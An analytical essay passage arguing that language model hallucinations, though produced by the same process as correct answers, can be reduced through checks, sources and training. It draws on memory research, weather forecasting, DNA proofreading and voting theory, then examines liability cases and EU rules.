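None of the methods described here requires finding a separate process that produces errors. More training text changes what a model can recall, a search adds the answer to the prompt, and a proof checker tests only the finished proof. When developers penalise wrong answers, they change the model's parameters according to its output, without knowing which parameters matter or why.

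Abstention comes closest to an exception, because a model can decline selectively only if right and wrong answers differ in some way that it can detect before it responds. The default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues traced in Claude may be one such mechanism. But reinforcement learning can strengthen such a mechanism even if no one has located it. The published methods work without interpretability tools, though AI companies don't publish every step of their training, and one of them may have used such tools as well.

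## What other systems that err through their ordinary method show

Human memory and eyesight, weather forecasting and DNA copying all produce errors by the same method that produces their correct results. Engineers have also built reliable machines from parts that sometimes fail. These cases can test the unfixability inference as a general rule. If the rule is that nobody can reduce errors that come from a system's ordinary method, one such system that has improved refutes it.

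Improvement in another system that errs through its ordinary method wouldn't show that language models will improve. That system may have improved because of something language models lack, so we also need to know what made the improvement possible. Likewise, a system whose errors have persisted doesn't show that language models' errors will persist.

### Memory

In *Knowledge and Error*, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ernst Mach* dates to 1905, the physicist and philosopher Ernst Mach wrote that "knowledge and error flow from the same mental sources" and that only success can tell them apart (quoted in *Quotes by Ernst Mach*). A note in the 1976 English edition tells of a man who loses his axe and suspects his neighbour's son, whose every movement then looks like a thief's. After the man finds the axe in his own ravine, the son no longer looks like a thief. The man could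 not tell from his first impression that it was wrong, and he learned of his mistake only by finding the axe.

Psychologists can produce false memories with a list of words. In *Creating False Memories*, Roediger and McDermott (1995) had people study lists of 12 words, such as bed, rest and awake, that were all associated with one word not on the list, in this case sleep. When participants recalled a list straight afterwards, they included the missing word 40% of the time, and they later recognised it with high confidence. In another experiment with more lists, false recall rose to 55%. On a later test, participants claimed to have seen the missing words about as often as the words they had seen.

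A common explanation is that reading "bed" and "rest" brings "sleep" to mind, and people then mistake having thought of the word for having read it. The same associations help them recall the real words, since remembering "bed" makes it easier to come up with "rest". But even for this experiment, some psychologists dispute that true and false memories come from the same process. They think true memories also draw on a separate record of the exact words, while false ones rely only on the gist.

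The error rate depends a lot on the list. Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists in *Norms for word lists that create false memories*. Some led at least 60% of people to recall the missing word, while the list for "king" led only about 10% to do so. Researchers designed these lists to cause errors, so the figures don't show how often memory fails in daily life. Koriat, Pansky and Goldsmith (2011) discuss a similar list for "needle" and call the research literature's view of memory "rather pessimistic".

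James Reason, a psychologist who studied accidents, argued more broadly in *Human Error* (1990) that many errors come from the same mental habits that make skilled action quick. When people lack information or attention, they tend to do what they most often do in similar situations. For example, someone who means to stop at the chemist on the way home may drive straight past, following the habit that gets him home on other days.

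Errors follow patterns, so designers can anticipate them, and Reason didn't conclude that they were beyond anyone's control. Many cash machines return the card before the money because customers who get the money first sometimes leave without the card. This order prevents an error without improving anyone's memory. A shopping list works in much the same way, as does giving a language model a document to read.

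### An illusion that survives its explanation

In 1889, Franz Carl Müller-Lyer published a drawing of lines that are the same length but look different. A line with an ordinary arrowhead at each end looks shorter than a line with fins that splay outwards at each end. People who measure the lines and read about the illusion still see it.

The psychologist Richard Gregory suggested that the fins in the Müller-Lyer illusion act as cues to distance. Splayed fins resemble the far corner of a room, while arrowheads resemble the near corner of a building. The visual system enlarges things that seem further away, which is why a friend across the street doesn't look tiny. On the page, where both lines are at the same distance, this normally useful adjustment causes an error. Researchers still disagree about whether Gregory was right.

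Marshall Segall, Donald Campbell and Melville Herskovits measured the Müller-Lyer illusion in many societies in the 1960s. For adults in Evanston, Illinois, the line that looked shorter had to be about a fifth longer before the two seemed equal. San foragers in southern Africa saw almost no difference. The researchers thought that growing up among rectangular buildings strengthened the illusion, though Dorsa Amir and Chaz Firestone have recently challenged this interpretation. If the researchers were right, experience can change an error that persists even after it is explained. For language models, that would favour training over instructions to be accurate.

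The illusion is the best of these cases for critics, because people have known for more than a century that it is an error and they still see it. But it seldom does harm, because anyone who needs the length can use a ruler. They read the ruler with the same eyes that misjudged the lines, but the fins don't affect how they read the numbers. A check can therefore rely on the process that made the mistake, as long as the check doesn't fail in the same circumstances.

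### Better forecasts from the same equations

Weather forecasters have spent decades improving a single process. They estimate the current state of the atmosphere from observations, then use equations for air motion, heat, gas pressure and conservation of mass to calculate what happens next. A program repeats the calculation in small time steps until it reaches the day of the forecast. It uses the same equations whether the forecast is right or wrong.

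Bauer, Thorpe and Brunet (2015), in *The quiet revolution of numerical weather prediction*, report that forecasts for three to ten days ahead had gained about one day of skill per decade, so a six-day forecast was by then as accurate as a five-day forecast had been ten years earlier. Forecasters measure this skill using the height at which air pressure falls to a certain level, correlating its predicted departures from normal with the actual ones. A correlation above 60% indicates a useful forecast, and one above 80% a very accurate one.

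Forecasters made better use of the same laws of physics. They improved their approximations for clouds and other processes too small for the program to calculate directly. They also got better at estimating the starting conditions, especially from satellite data. Forecasts for the southern hemisphere, which has fewer weather stations, had lagged behind those for the north but caught up after 1999.

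Forecasters can trace an error even when no part of the program is broken. A six-day forecast for 15 February 2014 was badly wrong over Europe. Researchers traced the error to the tropical eastern Pacific, where there were few wind observations. When they reran the forecast with that region held close to what had actually happened, the error over Europe fell by about half. Both runs used the same physics, so much of the error came from missing information. A language model that gives a wrong birthday because it never saw the right one has a similar problem, though developers usually can't trace an error so precisely.

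Weather forecasts have kept improving since 2015. The Met Office's *How accurate are our public forecasts?* says that its four-day forecast is now as accurate as its one-day forecast was 30 years ago. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts had its largest improvement in over a decade in 2025, according to its *2025 forecast evaluation met with positive feedback*. In *Forecast performance 2025*, Haiden and Chevallier report that the upgrade behind this improvement cut the number of large errors in temperature and wind speed by about 10% but hardly changed forecasts of cloud cover.

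Some of the latest gains came from a different method. In 2025, ECMWF began issuing forecasts from AIFS, a machine-learning system. Its errors for most variables are typically 5–15% smaller than those of the physics-based system, although it tends to underestimate the strength of tropical cyclones. These gains don't show that the old process could improve, and Marcus could cite them as a reason to replace a method instead of refining it. But AIFS is no closer to what he wants, because it also produces good and bad forecasts by the same computation.

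Weather forecasts have an error floor too. Tiny disturbances in the atmosphere grow until they make the forecast unreliable, so even excellent observations can't make a detailed forecast accurate months ahead. Forecasters have still made decades of progress, and the University of Georgia Extension's *How far out can we forecast the weather* describes research suggesting that they might gain another four or five days before they reach the limit.

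Forecasters can also estimate how far to trust a particular forecast. They run the program many times from slightly different starting conditions, chosen to reflect what they don't know about the present weather. If it rains in 70% of the runs, they can give a 70% chance of rain, then check over many such days whether it rained on about 70% of them. Sampling several answers from a language model is similar, but it varies only the random choice of tokens, so it doesn't test what the model would have answered if its training text had been slightly different.

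### Copying DNA in three steps

Before a cell divides, it copies its DNA, a double strand made from four bases that people abbreviate as A, C, G and T. A normally pairs with T, and C with G, so each old strand can serve as a template for a new one. An enzyme called DNA polymerase builds the new strand and sometimes inserts a wrong base. It does so at the same site and by the same reaction as when it inserts the right one. Three steps keep such errors rare:

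1. **Base selection.** The polymerase favours pairs with the right shape and works more slowly when the bases don't match. *Fidelity of DNA replication* estimates that it makes one error per 10,000 to 100,000 bases.
2. **Proofreading.** If a wrong base gets in, the end of the new strand tends to move to another site, usually on the same enzyme, which cuts the base off. The polymerase then tries again. This makes copying 100 to 1,000 times more accurate.
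3. **Mismatch repair.** Other proteins find mismatches in the finished strand and cut out the stretch around them, and a polymerase fills the gap.

A human cell has to copy about 12.8 billion bases. The background figures in *Selective Inhibition of DNA Polymerase Proofreading* give the following picture:

| After this step | Error rate | Errors in one copy of the genome |
|---|---|---|
| Base selection | 1 in 100,000 | About 128,000 |
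| Proofreading | 1 in 10 million | About 1,280 |
| Mismatch repair | 1 in 10 billion | About 1 |

The final rate agrees with the one that *Saccharomyces cerevisiae as a Model System for Eukaryotic Cell Biology* gives for humans. Each step's contribution varies between organisms. Mismatch repair makes copying about 100 times more accurate in bacteria, according to Tanneur, Dervyn and colleagues (2025) in *The mutational landscape of Bacillus subtilis conditional hypermutators*. *Mutator Suppression and Escape from Replication Error–Induced Extinction in Yeast* reports that disabling mismatch repair raised the mutation rate 157-fold in yeast strains whose main polymerase couldn't proofread, which means that repair had been correcting more than 99% of the errors.

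The polymerase still inserts wrong bases as often as before, but later steps remove nearly all of them. This shows that a process with a high error rate can be part of a reliable system.

The steps do depend on one another. Tanneur and colleagues found that mismatch repair in *Bacillus subtilis* becomes partly overloaded without proofreading. Human fact-checkers would have the same difficulty if a model gave them more false claims than they had time to check. The team also found that proofreading exaggerates the polymerase's existing biases, so the remaining errors are less evenly spread among the possible kinds. Filters for language models may also leave a less even mix of errors if they catch most guesses but miss most misleading associations.

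A mismatch also doesn't show which of the two bases is wrong. In the bacterium *E. coli*, the old strand carries chemical marks that the new one briefly lacks, so the repair proteins cut the new strand. Biologists don't yet know what guides the repair proteins in most other organisms. When a language model summarises a document, the document is somewhat like the old strand. A checker can compare the summary with it, but has no such original for an answer that comes from the model's parameters.

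Cells may make more copying errors than chemistry requires. Tanneur and colleagues describe a hypothesis that natural selection lowers mutation rates until any further gain is too small for selection to overcome the effects of chance. In artificial evolution experiments, bacteria have reached rates about ten times lower than those in nature. An error rate can therefore stay the same for a very long time because the pressure to reduce it is too weak. Similarly, developers who reward guessing weaken the pressure that training puts on language models to make fewer errors.

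### Majority votes among unreliable parts

In the 1950s, the mathematician John von Neumann studied how to build a reliable machine from parts that sometimes fail. One of his basic ideas was to have three parts do the same job and accept the result that at least two of them give. Suppose each part fails 10% of the time, independently of the others. The vote is wrong if exactly two fail or all three do:

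$$3\times0.1^2\times0.9+0.1^3=0.027+0.001=0.028$$

A machine takes the majority vote of three parts, each of which fails 10% of the time. If the parts fail independently, the vote fails 2.8% of the time, although no part has become more reliable. If they always fail together, the vote fails 10% of the time, just like a single part. Most real cases fall in between. If a shared cause makes the parts behave as one on half of all occasions, and they fail independently on the rest, the vote fails 6.4% of the time.

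Voting also needs parts that are usually right. If each part fails 60% of the time, the vote fails about 65% of the time. Von Neumann also accounted for failures in the device that counts the votes. A counter that independently reverses 1% of its results would raise the failure rate from 2.8% to about 3.7%.

Adding more voters may not help much when their errors are related. *Odds Law* (2026) gives a formula for how many independent voters a group of n is worth, where γ is the correlation between them:

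$$n_{\text{eff}}=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\gamma}$$

If the correlation between votes is 0.1, the vote share among a thousand voters fluctuates about as much as it would among ten independent voters, though the majority may not be right equally often. If something the voters have in common makes each of them more likely to be wrong than right on a question, the majority will get it wrong even with an unlimited number of voters. If this happens on 5% of questions, the majority will be wrong on those 5%.

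### Marcus's objection

Marcus thinks comparisons with human error are misleading. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, has defended language models by pointing out that people confabulate too. downes.ca's *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton’s weakest argument* reproduces Marcus's reply that human errors are very different, apart from hallucinations in disorders such as schizophrenia. In *Humans versus Machines*, Marcus writes that the reasons people say false things include lying, misremembering, failing to think something through, taking drugs and suffering from mental disorders. He argues that none of this makes up for the limitations of current AI, and that researchers shouldn't aim to reproduce human weaknesses.

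He is right that the resemblance to human error doesn't excuse the models' mistakes. A patient who gets the wrong dose from a program is no better off because doctors also make mistakes. And someone who hopes language models will become more reliable than people can't take much comfort from learning that the models err like people.

But the comparison with memory can refute a general rule without excusing anyone. The participants who recalled "sleep" were probably not lying or on drugs, and misremembering is on Marcus's own list. Marcus also compares different levels when he contrasts many human causes with one machine process. At the level of signals passing between neurons, a person's lies, slips and true statements all come from one process, and at the level of what caused a particular error, language models' errors have several causes too.

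His point about checking is stronger. A person who isn't sure of a date can look it up, but Marcus says models never do. That was a fair description of a chatbot answering from its parameters alone. But current models can search the web, open a source and revise a draft that conflicts with it, although the earlier tests of browsing and summaries showed that this doesn't remove every error.

People use the same visual system to make a mistake and to correct it with the ruler. This suggests that such a model can really check its answers even though the same process does both jobs, which Marcus could dispute. People are also poor at checking their memories without outside help, as when they confidently recognize words that were never on the list. The value of a check depends on whether it tends to fail on the same questions as the original answer. Researchers can measure this by asking one model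 the same question several times, or by asking several models.

### When the same model answers again

Self-consistency, a common method, applies von Neumann's idea to a single model. It samples several worked solutions to a problem and returns the most frequent answer. *Beyond Exponential Decay* (2025) reports that this raised accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, by 17.9 percentage points. In the Australia example, where the model gives Canberra 60% and Sydney 35%, a vote over a hundred samples would almost always return Canberra.

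If the two percentages were reversed, the vote would almost always return Sydney. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) proves that, in general, if the most probable answer is wrong, more samples push the vote's accuracy towards zero, even though at least one sample is more likely to be right.

Voting works best when a model's wrong answers are scattered, because the right answer can then win with much less than half the votes. If the right answer has a probability of 30% and no wrong answer has more than 10%, the right answer will almost always come first with enough samples. It will almost always lose if one wrong answer has a probability of 50%.

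*When Self-Consistency Backfires* (2026) found that, for small models, voting over 64 samples was less accurate than a single sample on most hard science problems. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, cites figures of 56.6% and 65.7% of problems for two models. These are shares of problems, so overall accuracy could still have risen. For example, if voting lowers the chance of a right answer from 10% to zero on two problems and raises it from 60% to 100% on a third, accuracy falls on two of the three problems but rises on average.

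Althoubi found that models' wrong answers to a problem were more often identical when the models reasoned in writing, even though a long argument can go wrong in many ways. He used Qwen3 models that can answer with or without written reasoning, so he could compare the two modes while keeping the parameters the same. Each model answered each problem eight times, and he calculated how often two randomly chosen wrong answers to the same problem were identical. For the 8-billion-parameter model on MATH-500, a set of maths problems, the figure was 38% without reasoning and 51% with it. The figure rose with reasoning in all ten comparisons, which covered five sets of problems and two sizes of model.

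Reasoning also made errors less common. On average, the share of problems where fewer than half of the samples were right fell from about 37% to 14%, which roughly cancelled out the harm to voting. On MATH-500, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors made with one sample, whether or not the models reasoned. Althoubi also tried seven ways of giving confident answers more weight, and none reliably beat a plain vote. The work is a single-author preprint on open models, so the largest commercial models may differ.

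Some models' answers hardly vary between runs. In *AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (2026), models had to reproduce the votes of individual people. Claude gave the same vote in all five runs for more than 99% of the voters, and Llama did so for 84–90%. Running a model five times did not measurably help the groups it represented worst, since repeating the same answer adds almost no information.

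### When different models agree on a mistake

A second model from another company may be a weaker check than it seems, because different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined how often pairs of models chose the same wrong answer on multiple-choice tests. On a test with three wrong options per question, two models that were both wrong agreed 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong options at random. On another test, with 349 models and mostly ten options per question, pairs that were both wrong agreed 42% of the time, compared with about 13% by chance.

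Agreement was higher between models from the same company, but also between more accurate models regardless of company. Some agreement is probably inevitable, because questions often include one tempting wrong option, and people fall for those too. The models also date from 2025 or earlier. Still, the trend weakens the hope that better models will be better at correcting each other. Kim and colleagues found that a model acting as judge overrated models less accurate than itself, because it marked their wrong answers as correct whenever it made the same mistake.

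In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), the models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best single model got 90.5%, partly because the vote included weaker models. At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions, but the vote often failed to pick out the right answer. A lawyer with the statute in front of her might pick it out much more often.

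Forecasts show the same tendency. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions and found that their errors had an average correlation of 0.77. By the formula above, averaging three such forecasts is worth about 1.2 independent ones. For human forecasters, the paper gives a range of 0.1–0.3, taken from other research, and the gap might be smaller if people had answered the same questions. Part of the models' correlation also does not come from shared training, because any two sensible forecasters will both be wrong when something surprising happens.

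Von Neumann's result therefore applies only weakly when language models vote on facts. Adding a check on the majority answer can also do harm. *When Does Overriding the Majority Vote Help?* (2026) distinguishes rescues, where a check replaces a wrong majority answer with a right one, from regressions, where it does the reverse. A check that makes 60 rescues and 40 regressions in 1,000 questions raises accuracy by only two percentage points, and 40 people who would have got a right answer get a wrong one.

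### What decides whether a comparison carries over

Much of the difference between the cases comes from whether errors produce feedback, whether an independent check is available, and whether anything signals doubt before an error causes harm.

| System | Feedback on errors | Independent check | Signal of doubt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recall of a word list | Rare in daily life | The written list | Weak, because false memories can feel certain |
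| Müller-Lyer illusion | Measuring the lines, which doesn't change how they look | A ruler | None in how the lines look |
| Weather forecasts | Daily comparison with the weather | New observations | Disagreement between runs |
| DNA copying | Natural selection over many generations | The old strand | The wrong shape of a mismatched pair |
| Majority vote | Tests of the parts | The other parts, if they fail independently | Disagreement between parts |

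Language models have these features for only some tasks. Feedback is best where a program can grade the result, as in mathematics and much of programming, because a developer can then train on millions of graded attempts. It is poor for obscure facts about people. A user who believes a false birthday won't report it, and the developer may have no record of the right date. Unlike forecasters, developers can't wait a day to see whether the answer was right.

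Checks on a language model's answers also vary in how independent they are. A proof checker and the text of a statute are strong checks because neither depends on what the model learned in training. Another language model is a weaker check, especially if it learned from similar text. Even a good source helps only if the system consults it, and people will often ask questions that no reliable source covers.

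Doubt is most useful for deciding when to consult a source, since checking everything takes too much effort. Models tend to signal some doubt when they guess about an unfamiliar person, but much less when they follow a misleading association. Someone who asks a chatbot about a popular myth and doesn't look it up may therefore get little warning of an error, like a person judging the Müller-Lyer lines without a ruler. A programmer whose code has to pass thorough tests is more like a weather forecaster, who soon finds out about errors and can learn from them.

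## What the argument changes in law and regulation

People can be harmed by acting on a model's wrong answer or by a false accusation in one. If they sue, the outcome can depend on whether the error was a malfunction and whether the developer could have avoided it. Critics say that errors are part of a model's normal operation. That claim can help or hurt the developer, depending on the legal rule.

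### Manufacturing and design defects

In the United States, someone who sues over a dangerous product usually has to show that it was defective. CALI's *Product Liability Based on Dangerous or Defective Condition*, a casebook chapter, reprints the definitions that the American Law Institute, an influential body of legal experts, published in 1998:

- A product has a manufacturing defect if it departs from its intended design, even if the maker took all possible care.
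- It has a design defect if a reasonable alternative design could have reduced or avoided a foreseeable risk, and leaving that design out made the product not reasonably safe.
- It can also be defective because its instructions or warnings are inadequate.

The difference between a departure from specifications and a faulty design decided *Ford v. Ledesma*, a 2007 case in Texas. Tiburicio Ledesma crashed his new pickup truck and blamed the rear axle, which had come apart. Ford said the crash had broken the axle. A jury awarded Ledesma about $215,000, but the Texas Supreme Court ordered a new trial because nobody had asked the jury whether the truck departed from Ford's specifications. The court held that a malfunction alone doesn't generally prove a defect. A claimant who blames the design has to prove that a safer design was available.

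A language model could have a manufacturing defect if, for example, a server loaded a damaged copy of its parameters and gave a patient the wrong dose. That copy would depart from the model the developer meant to release. But when a model names Sydney as Australia's capital, its parameters are normally the ones the developer released. A claimant could argue that the developer intended true answers, so any false one departs from the design. Courts would probably reject this, because it would turn nearly every design defect into a manufacturing defect, including that of a car that rolls over too easily, since its maker intended it to stay upright.

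The same-process claim therefore points to design defects, where the main question is what the developer could have done instead. The definition covers risks that an alternative design could have reduced, so a developer can't win just by proving that nobody can eliminate errors.

Suppose a chatbot answers 100,000 questions a year about drug doses and gets 1% of them wrong. A version that looked up each dose in an official reference would get 0.1% wrong and cost a cent more per question. For $1,000 a year, the company could have avoided 900 of its 1,000 errors. A patient injured by one of the errors would have a good argument that the chatbot's design was defective, even though the second version would still make 100 errors. If the second version avoided only 30% of the errors, the patient might struggle to show that it would have prevented the error that caused the injury.

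Abstention could be harder to argue for. Texas law requires claimants to prove that there was a safer alternative that would not have substantially impaired the product's usefulness. Declining half of all questions might impair a chatbot's usefulness too much, but a claimant might meet the requirement by proposing a chatbot that declines only when it can't confirm a dose.

Some states also use an older test of whether a product was more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. *The Contemporary Case for Consumer Expectations* (Clune, 2024) reports that about half of the states have eliminated or restricted this test. Where it still applies, a claimant may not need to show that anyone could have built a better model.

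Courts are still working out how product liability law applies to chatbots. *Garcia v. Character Technologies* concerned a teenager's death, not a factual error. The judge let almost all the claims go ahead, according to the Center for Humane Technology's *Legal Milestone in AI Accountability*, which supports the family's side. The ruling didn't decide whether the chatbot was defective.

### The EU's revised directive

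The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985 and expressly covers software. It applies to products placed on the market after 8 December 2026. (Older summaries say 9 December, but the EU corrected the date in May 2026.)

The directive applies the same test to manufacturing and design defects. A product is defective if it doesn't provide the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. A claimant doesn't have to describe a better design, and a product doesn't become defective merely because a better one appears. Still, a court could look at what competing models do when deciding what people may expect.

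Whether an error is a malfunction matters for the burden of proof. Claimants normally have to prove the defect, but a court must presume one if an "obvious malfunction" caused the harm during ordinary or foreseeable use. A developer could borrow Karpathy's point and argue that the model was only doing what it always does. A claimant could answer that a medical chatbot has obviously malfunctioned if it invents a dose, whatever process produced the error. The directive doesn't define the term, so courts will have to decide which reading to accept. Courts must also presume a defect if technical complexity makes proving one excessively difficult and the claimant shows that a defect is likely. The developer can try to rebut either presumption.

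A manufacturer can escape liability if nobody could have discovered the defect with the scientific knowledge of the time, although EU countries may restrict this defence. Showing that nobody could have fixed the defect is not enough. Developers who warn every user that their models make mistakes will probably find the defence hard to use.

Those warnings may also help developers because courts have to consider a product's labelling and instructions when deciding what safety people may expect. But a developer can't use its terms of service to exclude liability to an injured person. The directive covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and loss of private data. It doesn't cover damage to reputation, so someone falsely called a criminal by a chatbot will usually have to rely on a different law.

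### The duty to keep personal data accurate

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) requires companies to keep personal data accurate and take every reasonable step to correct or erase what is wrong. The privacy group noyb has invoked this requirement against OpenAI twice.

The first complaint, which noyb sent to the Austrian regulator in April 2024, was that ChatGPT kept giving the wrong date of birth for a public figure. Fortune's *Meta archnemesis turns his attention to OpenAI hallucinations* (2024) reports that this was Schrems. According to noyb's *ChatGPT provides false information about people, and OpenAI can't correct it* (2024), OpenAI replied that it couldn't correct the date, and that it could block answers to prompts containing his name only by blocking everything about him. OECD's *ChatGPT Generates Defamatory Falsehoods Leading to GDPR Violations* (2025) records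 the second complaint, from March 2025, about a Norwegian man whom ChatGPT had falsely accused of killing children. Neither complaint appears to have led to a published decision yet.

OpenAI's reported answer is plausible if correcting the date means changing the model's parameters so that every prompt about Schrems produces the right date. But noyb also objected that ChatGPT gave wrong dates instead of telling users that it didn't have the information. ChatGPT could avoid giving a wrong date by declining to answer or by searching the web. A regulator could therefore accept that OpenAI can't guarantee accuracy and still find that it didn't take every reasonable step.

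noyb says the problem is structural, and cites a New York Times report that chatbots invent information between 3% and 27% of the time. Such a wide range suggests that developers' choices affect the error rate a good deal, even if none of them brings it to zero.

### Warnings and fault in Walters v. OpenAI

In May 2023, the journalist Frederick Riehl used ChatGPT to research a lawsuit by a gun-rights group. OpenAI's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion for Summary Judgment* (2024) describes what happened. Riehl first pasted in parts of the legal complaint, and ChatGPT summarised them accurately. He then started a new conversation and gave ChatGPT only a link. It replied that it had no access to the internet, but later in the conversation it produced a summary in which Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzlement. The real lawsuit had nothing to do with Walters. Riehl, who had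 a copy of the complaint, soon confirmed the mistake.

When Walters sued OpenAI for defamation in Georgia, the company's defence relied on much the same premise that its critics use. Its expert attributed hallucinations to the models' "generative nature" and said that developers couldn't feasibly monitor the accuracy of every answer. OpenAI added that it had been a pioneer in reducing such mistakes and that no company had fully eliminated them.

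*What Walters v OpenAI tells us about AI hallucinations and defamation liability* (Tedone, 2026) sets out the three independent grounds on which the court ruled for OpenAI in May 2025. A reasonable reader in Riehl's position wouldn't have taken the output as fact, Walters hadn't shown that OpenAI was at fault, and he had no damages to recover.

Walters argued that OpenAI was negligent because it released ChatGPT knowing that it would make errors. *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, on Eric Goldman's blog, quotes the court's answer that this would make a developer liable for any mistaken output "no matter the care it took to reduce the risk". That would be strict liability, meaning liability without fault.

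OpenAI may still have been able to prevent the error. Walters presented no evidence of what a careful developer would have done, and he didn't challenge OpenAI's expert. A better-prepared claimant could have pointed out that ChatGPT summarised the document correctly when it had the text, and asked why OpenAI hadn't trained it to keep declining when it lacked the text. Goldman adds that a company as large as OpenAI more or less sets the industry standard by which courts judge it.

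The court also gave weight to OpenAI's repeated warnings and to Riehl's earlier experience with invented answers. Tedone doubts that disclaimers will remain as effective as people come to trust AI more. If she is right, a lower error rate could make each remaining error a greater legal risk for the developer, because readers would have better reason to believe it.

A developer is in a weaker position once it knows about a particular falsehood. Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI LLC* (2025) explains that Walters never asked OpenAI to correct the output, which under Georgia law also ruled out punitive damages. The law professor Eugene Volokh argues in Reason's *Large Libel Models Ruling in Germany, Allowing Liability Against Google AI* (2026) that a company could be liable if it learns that its software regularly repeats a specific false claim and doesn't promptly take reasonable steps to stop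 it. The company couldn't defend itself by saying that nobody can check every answer, since it would only have to stop one known claim. Blocking answers about the person, which OpenAI reportedly said it could do for Schrems, might be enough.

### Later rulings against Google

In January 2026, Google's AI Overviews, the summaries shown with its search results, confused two Munich publishers with other companies and linked them to scams. The publishers complained on 2 February but said a search on 10 February still produced much the same text, according to the judgment in LG München I (2026). On 28 May the court barred Google from repeating most of the claims, with fines of up to €250,000 for each violation.

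*Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?* (Vetrugno, 2026) explains that German law gives search engines some protection because they only list what others have written. A German court held that Google's AI overviews are different because each is a new text and can contain claims that appear in none of its sources. Google argued that users could check the links. According to Semafor's *German court rules on Google AI liability*, the court replied that the summaries would be pointless if users had to do that.

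German courts can grant an injunction like this without finding fault, so the publishers didn't have to show that Google could have prevented the error. If anything, the same-process claim supports the ruling, because Google's system composes false sentences the same way it composes true ones. The company therefore can't easily present the true sentences as its own service while treating the false ones as somebody else's statements.

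By the time of the judgment, the overview had changed and told readers not to confuse the publisher with the dubious company. Google said that machine learning had revised the text. This error could therefore be corrected within a few months, but we can't infer from one case how many others could be.

The law may still change. MediaPost's *Google Challenges Court Ruling Of Liability For False AI-Generated Claims* (2026) reports that Google is contesting the decision, and Germany's Federal Court of Justice may address similar questions in an appeal from Hamm.

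In July 2026, a Delaware judge let the activist Robby Starbuck continue his defamation suit against Google, according to Claims Journal's *Google Ordered to Defend Conservative Activist Starbuck's AI Defamation Suit* (2026). Starbuck says Google's chatbot Bard falsely accused him of serious crimes and that Google deliberately built in a bias against him. He says he learned of the bias from the chatbot itself. Because the parties had not yet exchanged evidence, the judge declined to rule out that such a program could understand its own programming. But Bard would have generated its account of the bias by the same procedure as the accusations, so that account needs just as much checking. If Google's records showed a deliberate bias, the errors would have a cause that Bard's correct answers don't share, and Google could hardly call them unavoidable.

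### Rules that allow some errors

Article 15 of the EU's AI Act of 2024 requires "high-risk" systems to perform consistently and to be appropriately accurate, but not perfect. Developers must state the level of accuracy, and how they measured it, in the instructions. The appropriate level depends partly on the state of the art, so it may rise as methods improve.

Article 15 of the EU AI Act covers high-risk uses such as screening job applicants, grading exams and assessing credit. A general chatbot doesn't fall under it merely because it answers questions about people. The Munich court noted that the Act adds only a right to complain to a supervisory authority to the remedies people already have.

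An amendment postponed the start of these duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the listed uses, and from August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026).

Suppose a company answers a million questions a year about people and cuts its error rate from 5% to 1%. Under a rule that forbids every error, it still breaks the law 10,000 times a year, and the only sure way to comply is to stop answering. A rule that requires it to declare its error rate would reward the improvement but would not help the people misrepresented in the remaining 10,000 answers. They need a right to have errors corrected or blocked, or to be compensated.

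A declared error rate can also mislead if it hides subjects where the model does badly or frequent refusals, so regulators would have to specify the test questions and require companies to report how often the model declines to answer.

Other rules make the user responsible for checking. *AI's Bullshitting Obscures Who's to Blame for Its Mistakes*, a Scientific American article by Glasgow philosophers, mentions a lawyer who got into trouble in 2023 for using court cases that ChatGPT had invented. A duty to check works well there, because a lawyer can look up a case in minutes. It works less well for a claim that a stranger embezzled money, because there may be no record to settle it.

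### "Unfixable" and "fixable" as excuses

OpenAI and noyb drew opposite conclusions from similar descriptions of how ChatGPT works. OpenAI argued in Georgia that errors follow from the nature of the technology, so one error doesn't prove negligence. In its Austrian complaint, noyb cited OpenAI's statement that ChatGPT predicts the next likely words. noyb's lawyer concluded that a system that can't produce accurate results can't be used to generate data about individuals.

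Both arguments rely on the fact that nobody can eliminate errors. This fact is a fair answer to the claim that OpenAI should never have released ChatGPT, but not to a claim that it left out a reasonable safeguard. It also doesn't justify a ban on all answers about people if a model could meet the duty of accuracy by declining to answer or looking up the facts.

A regulator can have good reasons to ban a particular use, such as setting drug doses without a pharmacist's check. The case for such a ban depends on the error rate, the harm and the lack of a check, and it would be just as strong if errors came from a separate process. Developers can also see from these reasons what would have to change. Italy's data protection authority raised ChatGPT's inaccuracy when it restricted the service in March 2023, but the restriction was temporary.

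The Glasgow philosophers worry that treating chatbots as agents shifts blame away from the people who program and use them. Calling errors unfixable can do the same, because people don't seem responsible for errors they couldn't have prevented.

Developers can also use the claim that errors are fixable as an excuse. According to noyb, OpenAI responded to the problem by saying that factual accuracy "remains an area of active research". That is true, but it doesn't commit the company to a date or an error rate, and it doesn't protect people whom ChatGPT misrepresents in the meantime. Progress can also reverse, as when GPT-5.1 made more incorrect claims than GPT-5. A regulator could require safeguards now, such as a working procedure for blocking falsehoods that people report, and relax them once a developer shows that its error rate on specified questions has fallen far enough.
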